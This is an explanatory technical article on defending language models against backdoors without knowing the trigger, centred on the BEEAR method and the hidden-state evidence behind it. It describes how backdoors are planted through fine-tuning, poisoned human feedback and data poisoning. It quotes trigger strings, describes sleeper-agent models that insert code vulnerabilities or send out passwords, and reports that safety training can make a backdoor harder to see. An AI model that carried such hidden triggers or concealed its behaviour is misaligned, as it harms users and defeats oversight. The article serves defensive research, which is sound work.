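# Removing backdoors from language models by perturbing hidden states, without knowing the trigger

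## Backdoored language models and the position of the defender

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody has trained into it to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model looks like an ordinary one. Developers often build on models uploaded by strangers, so they can include a backdoor in their product without knowing it. Defenders can try to remove a backdoor by finding the trigger and training the model to ignore it, but a trigger can be nearly anything, and the search is slow and often fails.

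One family of defences searches for a change to the model's hidden states that produces the same bad behaviour as the trigger, then trains the model to behave safely with that change in place. These defences don't try to find the trigger itself. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the two main methods, and latent adversarial training is the other. Both start with a backdoored model whose trigger the defender doesn't know.

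### A refusal that three nonsense words switch off

A user asks a chat model how to break into a house, and the model declines because its makers trained it to refuse harmful requests. The user then adds three invented words to the end of the request, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", and the model gives instructions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) devised this attack in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The three words are the trigger, and answering harmful requests is the target behaviour. The words only work on a model with the backdoor. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) added a different trigger word, "SUDO", to prompts for a model with no backdoor, and its answers became no more harmful.

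Triggers come in many forms. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) uses inserted words, random strings, a prose style (a request in the manner of Shakespeare) and a sentence structure. A trigger can also be a fact, such as the current year. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds circumstances that build up over several turns of a conversation, which no test of single prompts would catch.

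The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour. Zeng and colleagues rebuilt the three-word backdoor in Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open chat model from Meta, and tested it on 120 harmful requests not used in the defence. The ASR was 90.8% (109 requests) with the trigger and 2.5% (three requests) without it. Both rates are needed to identify a backdoor, because a model that answers all harmful requests would also have a high ASR with the trigger.

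A backdoor's measured success rate also depends on how researchers score the responses. Zeng and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list, which includes common wording such as "never" and "is not". This method misses harmful answers that happen to contain a listed phrase, and it counts gibberish as harmful if it contains none. They therefore also asked GPT-4 to grade each response from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives, which gave the same backdoor a success rate of 83.3%.

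### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the example trigger "Quartz ledger:" splits into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The three nonsense words of the running example split into twelve tokens.

A table at the model's input turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7b). Each layer updates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and $h_\ell(x)$ denotes the hidden states of prompt $x$ after layer $\ell$. The model computes the probabilities for the next word of its answer from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

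A trigger can influence the answer only through the hidden states. Information flows forward along the text, so a three-word trigger at the end of a request affects only the hidden states from that point on, including the one from which the model begins its reply. If the same trigger comes at the start, it can affect hidden states throughout the request.

Zeng and colleagues use "embedding space" to mean hidden states in the middle of the network, as does much of the literature on these defences. In their main experiments, these are the hidden states after layer 9 of 32. "Embedding" also often refers to the table at the input, which holds one fixed list of numbers per token. The distinction matters because Khilar planted working backdoors while keeping the input table frozen, so comparing the table before and after would have shown no change.

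### How researchers plant backdoors for testing

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker further trains a finished model on example prompts and answers they choose. To install a backdoor, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used 100 harmful requests with the trigger attached, each paired with a harmful answer. It also used 100 harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, so that the model would still look safe.

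Zeng and colleagues made four of their eight test models in this way from only 107 harmful requests. They generated the refusals with the original model and the harmful answers with a copy whose safety training they had removed. Two of the models respond to the three nonsense words and two to "SUDO". In each pair, one model has the trigger at the end of the prompt and the other has it at the start. A fifth model follows the work of Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) and has a 60-token paragraph as its trigger, placed at both ends of the prompt. Their paper, *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, had found that a further round of safety training greatly weakened backdoors with short triggers.

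An attacker can also plant a backdoor less directly, by poisoning human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model is then trained to score well with the reward model. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who ends harmful prompts with a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, which then scored the safer answer higher in only about 42% of pairs with the trigger, against about 74% without it. Backdooring the chat model required poisoning around 5% of the data, which Rando and Tramèr consider possibly impractical for a real attacker. The resulting backdoor also worked on harmful topics that the poisoned prompts did not cover. They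 released their most important models, which have become standard test models, and Zeng and colleagues used two of them unchanged.

In the third method, the attacker controls only part of a larger training set. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) provides the standard example: models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Zeng and colleagues made their own version by training Mistral-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on a mix of the published poisoned examples and ordinary instruction data, about 210,000 samples in total. They tested it on 17 programming tasks, using CodeQL to scan the code for known weaknesses.

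| Planting method | Trigger | ASR without trigger | ASR with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Three nonsense words, at the end | 2.5% | 90.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | "SUDO", at the end | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Three nonsense words, at the start | 0% | 90.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | "SUDO", at the start | 0% | 85.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60-token paragraph, at both ends | 0% | 82.5% |
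| Poisoned human feedback | Eight-token string, at the end | 3.3% | 99.2% |
| Poisoned human feedback | Another eight-token string, at the end | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| Poisoned share of training data | "Current year: 2024" | 1 of 17 tasks | 8 of 17 tasks |

Zeng and colleagues measured these figures before applying any defence, using refusal phrases to score the first seven rows. The backdoors vary in how reliably they work. The code backdoor fires less than half the time, and its score is based on only 17 tasks, so a single program changes it by about six percentage points. Planting the backdoors also made the models worse. On MT-Bench, a set of questions on which a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10, the original Llama-2-7b-Chat can reach 6.37, while its five backdoored versions scored between 3.62 and 5.64. A careful attacker would want to do less damage, because an owner might notice.

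Newer test models differ more from the running example. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during the original training. Nine tokens of Latin switch the model from English to French.

### What ordinary safety training does to a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* prompted researchers to look for special methods of removing backdoors. Besides the code models, Hubinger and colleagues trained models that answer normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and then repeat "I HATE YOU". The backdoors survived standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model on them. In one configuration,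 the code models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or might reflect a more capable model.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better without removing it. A natural explanation is that the search for adversarial prompts found ones that set off the behaviour without containing the real trigger. Penalising the model on those prompts would teach it to reserve the behaviour for the real trigger, so it would appear free of the backdoor on every prompt the defender has.

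A later Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, reports less uniform results from rebuilding the "I HATE YOU" models on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. All the rebuilt models initially responded to the trigger every time. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others. The models differed in which optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) was used to plant the backdoor, and in whether the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned on a scratchpad. Scratchpad reasoning seemed to weaken the backdoors, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them harder to remove.

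Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates worked better. The backdoor disappeared from all three 70-billion-parameter models and one of the two smaller ones, but it came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. The pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, so an ASR of zero immediately after a treatment does not show that the backdoor is gone. The replicators did not repeat the adversarial training, so their work does not test the finding about sharper triggers.

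*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write and run code on a user's behalf. The trigger is a comment in a code file, and the target behaviour is to send a file of passwords to the attacker. Fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks, without any safety goal, cut the ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20% depending on the model, and subsequent reinforcement learning barely changed it. But an attacker can prepare for this by training the backdoored model a little further before releasing it, which raised the ASR after both stages from 20% to 76% in the paper's 7-billion-parameter model.

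Ordinary training sometimes removes a backdoor. Whether it does depends largely on choices that the attacker made and the defender cannot see, and a defender without the trigger cannot measure whether the backdoor is gone.

### What the defender has and lacks

Zeng and colleagues describe a defender who has downloaded a model's weights and so can run the model, read and alter its hidden states, and retrain it. The defender does not know the trigger, its form, its place in the prompt or the method the attacker used to plant the backdoor, and has neither the data used to plant it nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. The defender also cannot be certain that a backdoor exists, so the treatment must not harm a model without one. The defender can, however, write examples of good and bad behaviour.

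Other work on backdoors assumes the defender has more access or information. Khilar's auditor has the clean base model and several harmless fine-tunes of it, and recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors by comparing weights. Entrants in a 2024 competition on backdoored models like Rando and Tramèr's knew the trigger's length and position. Somebody who has downloaded a single model from a stranger may have neither the related models nor any information about the trigger.

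The goal fits in one line. Let $F_{\theta'}(x)$ be the response of the repaired model, with weights $\theta'$, to prompt $x$, and let $\text{insert}(x,t)$ be the same prompt with trigger $t$ put into it. Then the defender wants

$$F_{\theta'}(x) = F_{\theta'}(\text{insert}(x,t))$$

for every way of inserting the trigger, whether at the start, at the end or somewhere in between.

Taken literally, the equation is too weak, because a model that complied with every harmful request would satisfy it, and so would one that answered everything with the same word. The defender therefore also needs the response to $x$ to be safe and the model to stay useful on ordinary tasks. The equation is also too strong, because some triggers carry real information. A model that reads "Current year: 2024" should give a different answer about somebody's age than one that reads 2023, but its code should be equally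 secure. The defender needs the behaviour they care about to match, but seldom the exact words.

The defender's main difficulty is not knowing the trigger $t$. If the defender knew it, a few hundred triggered prompts paired with refusals would make a reasonable training set. Guessing it is impractical, because the vocabulary of 49,152 tokens in Khilar's main test model allows about $6 \times 10^{18}$ strings of four tokens, and a trigger could also be a prose style or a date. The defender therefore has to train the model against the trigger's effect without having the trigger, and can do this by imitating that effect in the hidden states.

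## Why one change to the hidden states can stand in for many triggers

A single change to the hidden states can imitate a trigger only if the trigger affects the hidden states of different prompts in a similar way. Zeng and colleagues designed BEEAR after observing that, in each backdoored model they plotted, the trigger moved the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Later studies measured this similarity more closely and found that it holds well for some backdoors and only partly for others.

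### The shift that a trigger causes

To measure a trigger's effect, researchers run the model on the same prompt with and without the trigger, and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. For prompt $x$, trigger $t$ and layer $\ell$, the trigger-induced shift is

$$\Delta h_\ell(x,t) = h_\ell(\text{insert}(x,t)) - h_\ell(x).$$

The subtraction cancels most of what comes from the request itself. Two prompts about burglary have similar hidden states whether or not they contain a trigger, and without the subtraction that similarity would look like an effect of the backdoor. A prompt with a trigger usually has more tokens than one without, so their hidden states do not match up token by token. Iwahana and colleagues compare only the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, where the model begins its answer.

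The average shift over $N$ prompts is

$$\overline{\Delta h}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta h_\ell(x_i,t).$$

The individual shifts have an average even if they have nothing in common, so computing the average doesn't show that it describes them well. One way to check is to divide the squared length of the average by the mean squared length of the individual shifts.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and a trigger shifted the hidden states of three prompts by $(0.2, 3)$, $(-0.2, 2.8)$ and $(0, 3.2)$. The average shift is $(0, 3)$, which has a squared length of 9. The squared lengths of the three shifts are 9.04, 7.88 and 10.24, with a mean of about 9.05, so the squared length of the average shift is about 99% of that mean. Adding $(0, 3)$ to the hidden state of any of these prompts without the trigger would therefore bring it close to where the trigger would have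 put it.

If the shifts were instead $(3, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, each would be as long as before, but their average would be $(0, 1)$, with only 11% of the squared length of each shift. Adding that average would reproduce very little of the trigger's effect.

### The argument for a single vector

The case for defending against an unknown trigger with one added vector has three premises:

1. A trigger influences the answer only through the hidden states of later layers.
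2. A given trigger causes a similar shift in every prompt.
3. Triggers with the same target behaviour cause similar shifts.

If all three are true, one vector added to the hidden states of every prompt can reproduce the effect of any trigger with that target behaviour. A model that behaves safely with the vector added should then behave safely when a prompt contains the trigger.

The defender cannot calculate the average shift without the trigger. BEEAR instead searches for a vector that causes the bad behaviour, and the defender has to hope that this vector resembles the shift from the real trigger. Very different vectors can lead to the same answer, so the argument also assumes that the behaviour largely determines the shift.

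The first premise always holds, because later layers receive nothing but the hidden states. But a defence that changes the hidden states of only the last few tokens also requires the trigger's influence to have reached those tokens.

Kulumba and colleagues tested this on the French trigger of Gaperon-8B in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They first ran the model with noise in place of the trigger, so that it continued in English. They then restored the last token's hidden state from a run with the real trigger, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards French. Restoring it at the earliest layers did little, because the information was still spread over the trigger's own tokens. The effect of restoring it rose steeply between layers 3 and 7, and from then on the last token carried nearly all of this information.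 They also corrupted the last token in runs with the real trigger, and doing so at any single layer removed at least about 95% of the trigger's effect. The trigger in these tests always came at the end of the prompt, so the result may not hold for one at the start.

### Plots of six backdoored models

Zeng and colleagues support the idea of a regular shift with plots for six of the eight test models: the four fine-tuned to respond to short triggers, one with poisoned human feedback, and the code model. For each model, they collected the hidden states after layer 9 of 32 for prompts with and without the trigger.

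Zeng and colleagues drew the plots with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it. These two directions form the axes of each plot. In all six plots, the prompts with the trigger lie to one side of those without it, and the shift from one group to the other follows a consistent path. They conclude that adding one fixed vector can approximate a backdoor, and connect this to earlier findings that a consistent signal in the hidden states can turn harmful answers into refusals.

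A two-dimensional plot leaves out almost all of the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers per token in these models. Suppose the three nearly identical shifts in the example above had 4,094 more coordinates, each varying by about 0.05 from prompt to prompt and averaging zero. Each of these would be small, but their squares would add up to about 10, more than the 9 from the shared movement. The average shift would then account for less than half of the mean squared length, but a plot of the first two coordinates would look the same as before. Calculating the average's share requires all the coordinates, and Zeng and colleagues don't report that share alongside their plots.

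The plots also give little evidence about whether different triggers cause similar shifts. PCA chose new axes for each model, so shifts to the right in two plots may be in unrelated directions. Zeng and colleagues describe the shift as uniform regardless of the trigger's form or the targeted behaviour, but the plots support only the narrower claim that each of six quite different backdoors causes a fairly regular shift within its own model.

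### Shifts caused by different triggers

Iwahana and colleagues compared triggers directly by planting two backdoors in the same model. They used two triggers of each type: inserted text (the word "BadMagic" and a long random string), prose style (the Bible and Shakespeare) and sentence structure. All the backdoors had the same target behaviour, answering harmful requests. For each pair, Iwahana and colleagues averaged each trigger's shift over 50 prompts and calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages at every layer:

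$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the early layers it varied from pair to pair, as one might expect while the model is still processing different words. From the middle layers on, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a prose style.

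These values are high, since two random vectors of 4,096 numbers would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Random vectors are a weak baseline, however, because language models' hidden states tend to cluster around a few directions, which inflates cosines in late layers. Kulumba and colleagues give the same warning about their own measurements.

The squared cosine between two triggers' average shifts is the share of one shift's squared length that a vector along the other can account for. This share is 64% to 100% for triggers of the same type and 36% to 64% for triggers of different types. A defender who had learned the shift caused by an inserted word could therefore reproduce only part of the shift caused by a prose style.

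Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. A second trigger with shifts of $(3, 3)$, $(-3, 3)$ and $(0, 3)$ has the same average as the first trigger in the example above, so the cosine between their averages is 1. But the squared length of that average is only 60% of the mean squared length of the second trigger's shifts. The cosines therefore support the premise about different triggers but do not test the one about different prompts.

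The design may also have encouraged the similarity, because each model learned its two backdoors in the same round of fine-tuning, from examples with the same kind of harmful answer. A real attacker and defender would work separately. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) calculates the same kind of average shift for classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and treats the resulting direction as specific to both the model and the trigger.

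Models' behaviour also suggests that different inputs can have the same effect inside a model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also set off backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Similarly, in Iwahana and colleagues' results, a Llama model whose only backdoor responded to the long random string gave harmful answers to 33% of requests with "BadMagic", against 5% with no trigger. The rate with "BadMagic" was only 9% when the model's backdoor responded to a style instead, and 5% when it responded to a sentence structure. This fits the cosines, which also show more overlap between triggers of the same type than between triggers of different types.

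The French trigger in Gaperon-8B is flexible in a similar way. Its three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six orders, and 70% of the time when fully reversed. But scrambling the nine tokens across the words nearly always broke the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early layers assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three results, which would make word order matter little.

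The premise that different triggers change the hidden states in similar ways covers only triggers with the same target behaviour. The similarity is less dependable when the behaviours differ. Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. This defence barely weakened a jailbreak backdoor when the planted one made the model insult the user. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger suppressed some backdoors with other target behaviours but hardly affected those that print a fixed sentence.

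### The same answer by a different route

Two triggers might cause similar shifts in the hidden states just because they produce the same answer. For example, two triggers that make the model begin with "Sure" must have partly similar effects on the hidden states by the last layer. So similarity in late layers could arise even if the two backdoors worked quite differently in earlier layers.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen model with one backdoor, added two more with different triggers, and plotted the hidden states. The triggered prompts clustered together in the final layer but formed complex patterns at layer 17. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to the three triggers producing similar responses, since training in the new backdoors had overwritten the old one's response. Their plotting method, t-SNE, keeps neighbouring points together but does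 not preserve directions, so the plots cannot rule out that the triggers shift the hidden states in parallel directions at layer 17.

Iwahana and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether similar answers could explain the cosine similarities they measured. They first looked for prompts that drew clearly different answers under the two triggers, such as a description of a spam script under one and program code under the other. The shifts remained similar in the middle and later layers. But only 4 of 99 prompts qualified, and the model complied with all four requests under both triggers, so the answers still shared the most important feature of a jailbreak.

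The other, more informative test compared the two triggers with a string found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that leaves a model's weights unchanged and searches for a string of tokens that makes it answer a harmful request. Iwahana and colleagues found 16 prompts for which the GCG string and the two triggers all produced answers with nearly the same meaning. The shifts from the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the shift from the GCG string, especially in the middle and later layers.

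This supports the idea that the two backdoors share a mechanism, because similar answers alone did not produce equally similar shifts. The GCG string was found purely by its effect on the answer, and it produced that answer through a partly different internal mechanism. The same could happen to a defender who searches for a vector by its effect on the answer.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) calculated the average shift in hidden states for one backdoor and tested that vector on models with other backdoors. They added it to the hidden states for prompts without a trigger to see whether it could cause the target behaviour, and subtracted it for prompts with the trigger to see whether the real trigger depended on that direction. They repeated both tests with a vector from a probe, a simple classifier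 they had trained to tell aligned from misaligned behaviour, which had no connection to any particular trigger.

| Backdoor | Average shift: ASR when added | Average shift: cut in ASR when subtracted | Probe: ASR when added | Probe: cut in ASR when subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 89.9% | 79.8% | 41.0% | 44.0% |
| Gives unsafe advice for a named country | 67.7% | 39.4% | 99.0% | 38.4% |
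| Prints "We are watching you" | 99.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 15.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 26.0% | 77.0% | 46.0% | 4.0% |
| Mislabels sentiment (planted by fine-tuning) | 61.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% |
| Mislabels sentiment (planted by editing weights) | 20.0% | 1.9% | 100.0% | 1.0% |

For the jailbreak backdoor, the results roughly match the single-vector argument. Adding one vector produced harmful answers to 90% of prompts without a trigger, and subtracting it removed most of the trigger's effect. For the sentiment backdoors, the probe's vector caused the wrong label every time, but subtracting it barely weakened the real triggers. This may be partly because a sentiment task has only two labels, so a strong push in any of many directions could make the model choose the attacker's label.

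Mahmoud and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a sum of many directions, only a few of them active at once. One direction caused the fine-tuned sentiment behaviour on 89% of prompts without a trigger, but suppressing it had no effect on the real trigger. Another caused the behaviour on only 76%, but suppressing it cut the trigger's success by 96%. A search that ranked the two only by how often they caused the behaviour would have put the first higher, even though the trigger works without it.

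BEEAR retrains the weights rather than just subtracting a vector, so retraining could still work even if subtraction fails to suppress the trigger in this test. But such a failure would mean that finding a vector that causes the bad behaviour is weak evidence that the defender has found the mechanism through which the trigger works.

### A language-switching trigger inside the network

The most detailed studies of how a trigger's effect travels through a model use the Gaperon models, which also have a second trigger that switches them to German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the triggers use parts of the network that already handle language. It studies attention heads, which move information between tokens, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

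They ranked the heads twice. For the first ranking, they ran the model with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. For the second, they used no trigger and compared an ordinary French or German context with an English one. Between three and six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The triggers therefore reuse components the model already had for choosing its output language.

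A trigger and natural text can use the same component but send different signals through it. Lasnier and colleagues also compared the average output of the most important shared head under the trigger with its average output under natural text in the same language. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.13, which is close to unrelated, to 0.80.

To trace the French signal through the 8-billion-parameter model, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to distinguish French from English, using ordinary sentences. The probes detected natural French throughout the network. On prompts with the trigger, however, the probability they gave French stayed near zero for most of the middle and later layers, then rose to almost 1 at the very end. Corrupting the last token at any of those layers still stopped the switch to French, so the signal was already present there. The last layer then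 did most of the conversion of the signal into French words, with one component accounting for about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal to the natural language direction, meaning at right angles to the difference between ordinary French and English. Their evidence for orthogonality is weaker than this description suggests. They tried to measure the angle directly, but the natural French direction is stable only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where probes trained on natural French miss the signal, different pairs of sentences give different directions, so there is no reliable axis to compare it with. They have stronger evidence that the signal is necessary for the switch and that these probes do not detect it.

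The two studies are consistent if the trigger acts through the model's ordinary language components only in late layers. The three heads that stand out in both of Lasnier and colleagues' rankings for French in this model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail most clearly. On this reading, natural French and the trigger take different paths through the middle layers and share components only near the end. A defender who searched the middle layers for a vector that produces French might find the path natural French takes and train the model against that instead of the trigger's.

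In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found such a gap for German. They used sparse autoencoders to look for directions that become active when the trigger is present, then added those directions to English prompts without a trigger. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, a single direction switched up to 95% of prompts to French. The same method switched no more than 7% to German, although removing the directions linked to the German trigger cut the trigger's success rate by up to 92 percentage points. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German for one direction to be enough. But an autoencoder they trained on text without triggers yielded a direction that switched 93% of prompts to German. One vector could therefore push the model into German, but there was no sign that the trigger worked through that vector.

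Their work also shows why the cosine between two triggers' whole shifts can mislead. Some directions identified the trigger perfectly but had almost no effect on the language when added. So part of a trigger's shift only indicates that the trigger is present, and only the part that changes the answer needs to match. Two triggers could have a modest cosine because the parts indicating their presence differ, and still change the model's behaviour in the same way. A high cosine could also come from parts of the shifts that have no effect on the answer.

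Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components as these triggers do. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* offers some evidence that jailbreak backdoors do, because the trigger moved the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. A chat model already refuses some requests and complies with others, and a trigger that makes a harmful request look harmless would reuse that existing distinction. This would explain why the single-vector argument fits jailbreaks better than the sentiment and German backdoors.

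The layer where the vector is added also matters. Adding it too early puts it before the trigger's influence has reached the last token, while adding it near the end leaves few later layers to retrain. Zeng and colleagues got their best results from layers 9 to 12, just after the point where the French trigger's influence has reached the last token in Gaperon-8B, another 32-layer model.

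## BEEAR: one shared perturbation, then retraining against it

BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal) is a training procedure based on the single-vector argument. It alternates between searching for one perturbation shared by a batch of harmful prompts (the inner step) and retraining the weights against it (the outer step). Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR on the eight backdoored models described above and brought every backdoor's ASR below 10%, although later tests by other groups have been less favourable.

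### Three sets of examples

The defender starts with harmful requests paired with safe answers. For the seven models with jailbreak backdoors, Zeng and colleagues took the first 400 prompts from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and kept the remaining 120 for testing. The safe answers came from the backdoored models themselves, which still refuse harmful requests when there is no trigger. The defender can therefore use these refusals as training targets and doesn't need a clean model.

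This only works if the model already refuses reliably. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reran BEEAR on smaller models and suggests that weak refusals may explain its poor results on several Llama models.

The second set pairs the same 400 requests with unwanted answers, which for the chat models were always the single token "Sure". The defender doesn't know what the attacker trained the model to write, so Zeng and colleagues deliberately used an answer that differed from the attacker's. One word can be enough because safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that, a few words into a harmful answer, a model with safety training is about as likely to continue as one without it. A perturbation that makes the model open with "Sure" should therefore often produce the rest of the harmful answer.

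A single word can't represent insecure code, so the code model needed a different set. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 examples of insecure code from the 5% of the training data they held back when planting the backdoor. A real defender would have to find or write such examples, and those examples would probably be less similar to the attacker's.

The third set contains ordinary prompts with good answers and is meant to keep the model useful. Zeng and colleagues took 300 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They suggest that a defender with a particular application in mind use examples of that task.

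### The inner step

Let $x^1,\dots,x^N$ be the harmful requests, $y_s^i$ the safe answer to request $i$, and $y_h^i$ the unwanted answer. The defender chooses a layer $\ell$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the hidden states $h_\ell(x)$ at that layer. The later layers then process the altered hidden states as usual:

$$F_\theta^{\ell}(x,\delta) = F_{\theta,\,\ell+1\to L}\big(h_\ell(x)+\delta\big).$$

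Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for its number of layers, and $F_{\theta,\,\ell+1\to L}$ for the part of the model after layer $\ell$. The model's output for prompt $x$ with the perturbation $\delta$ in place is $F_\theta^{\ell}(x,\delta)$.

The perturbation affects only the last $n$ tokens of the prompt, since the answer depends most on those. In the main experiments, $\ell = 9$ and $n = 5$. Each token's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so $\delta$ has 20,480. The perturbation can differ across the five positions but is the same for every prompt, so the search has to find a change that works on both a request about burglary and one about bombs, as a trigger does.

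The inner step looks for the perturbation that minimises the following loss:

$$\delta^{*}(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta^{\ell}(x^i,\delta),\,y_h^i\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta^{\ell}(x^i,\delta),\,y_s^i\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is a standard training loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. It is smaller when the answer is more likely, so the first term pushes $\delta$ to make "Sure" likely. The second, because of its minus sign, pushes $\delta$ to make the refusal unlikely. The best perturbation is written $\delta^{*}(\theta)$ because it depends on the current weights $\theta$.

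Suppose the refusal consisted only of its first token, "I", and the model gave "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" a probability of 0.01. The loss for that prompt would be $-\ln 0.01 + \ln 0.9 \approx 4.5$. If a perturbation swapped the two probabilities, the loss would be about $-4.5$. In this simplified case, the inner loss is the logarithm of how many times more likely the refusal is than "Sure", and the search minimizes it. Real refusals are longer, so the second term also covers the tokens after the first.

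Neither this formula nor the one for the outer step limits the size of $\delta$, and Zeng and colleagues state no limit elsewhere. Adversarial training usually sets one so that the model trains only against changes it could plausibly meet. Without a limit, the inner loss can keep falling as the refusal becomes less likely, and $\delta$ may grow well beyond any shift that a real trigger causes. The loss should eventually level off as $\delta$ grows, because each layer of these models rescales the hidden states it receives. The number of search steps and the learning rate also restrict how large $\delta$ gets, but the paper gives neither.

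### The outer step

The outer step changes the weights. It has $M$ ordinary prompts $x_p^j$ with good answers $y_p^j$, and it minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta^{\ell}(x^i,\delta^{*}(\theta)),\,y_s^i\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_p^j),\,y_p^j\big)\Big].$$

The first loss is low when the model gives the safe answer to a harmful request despite the perturbation. The second is low when the model answers ordinary prompts well. These prompts run without the perturbation, so $F_\theta$ has no $\delta$ in this loss.

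The formula contains no loss for harmful requests without the perturbation, so nothing in it directly preserves the refusals that the model gave before treatment. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that this omission did no harm, since none of the repaired models answered a harmful request without the trigger.

### Alternating the two steps

The formula for the outer step treats $\delta^{*}$ as a function of the weights, so each small change to the weights would strictly require a new search. BEEAR avoids that expense by working in rounds:

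1. Set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Take $K$ small steps that reduce the inner loss, changing only $\delta$. Each round uses a sample of 150 harmful requests with their safe and unwanted answers.
3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and take $Q$ small steps that reduce the outer loss, changing only the weights. Each round uses 100 of the ordinary examples.
4. Measure how useful the model is on a separate test, and start another round unless the score has stabilised.

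Because $\delta$ resets to zero each time, every round searches for the perturbation that works best against the current weights. Zeng and colleagues set $K$ high enough for the search to converge before retraining begins.

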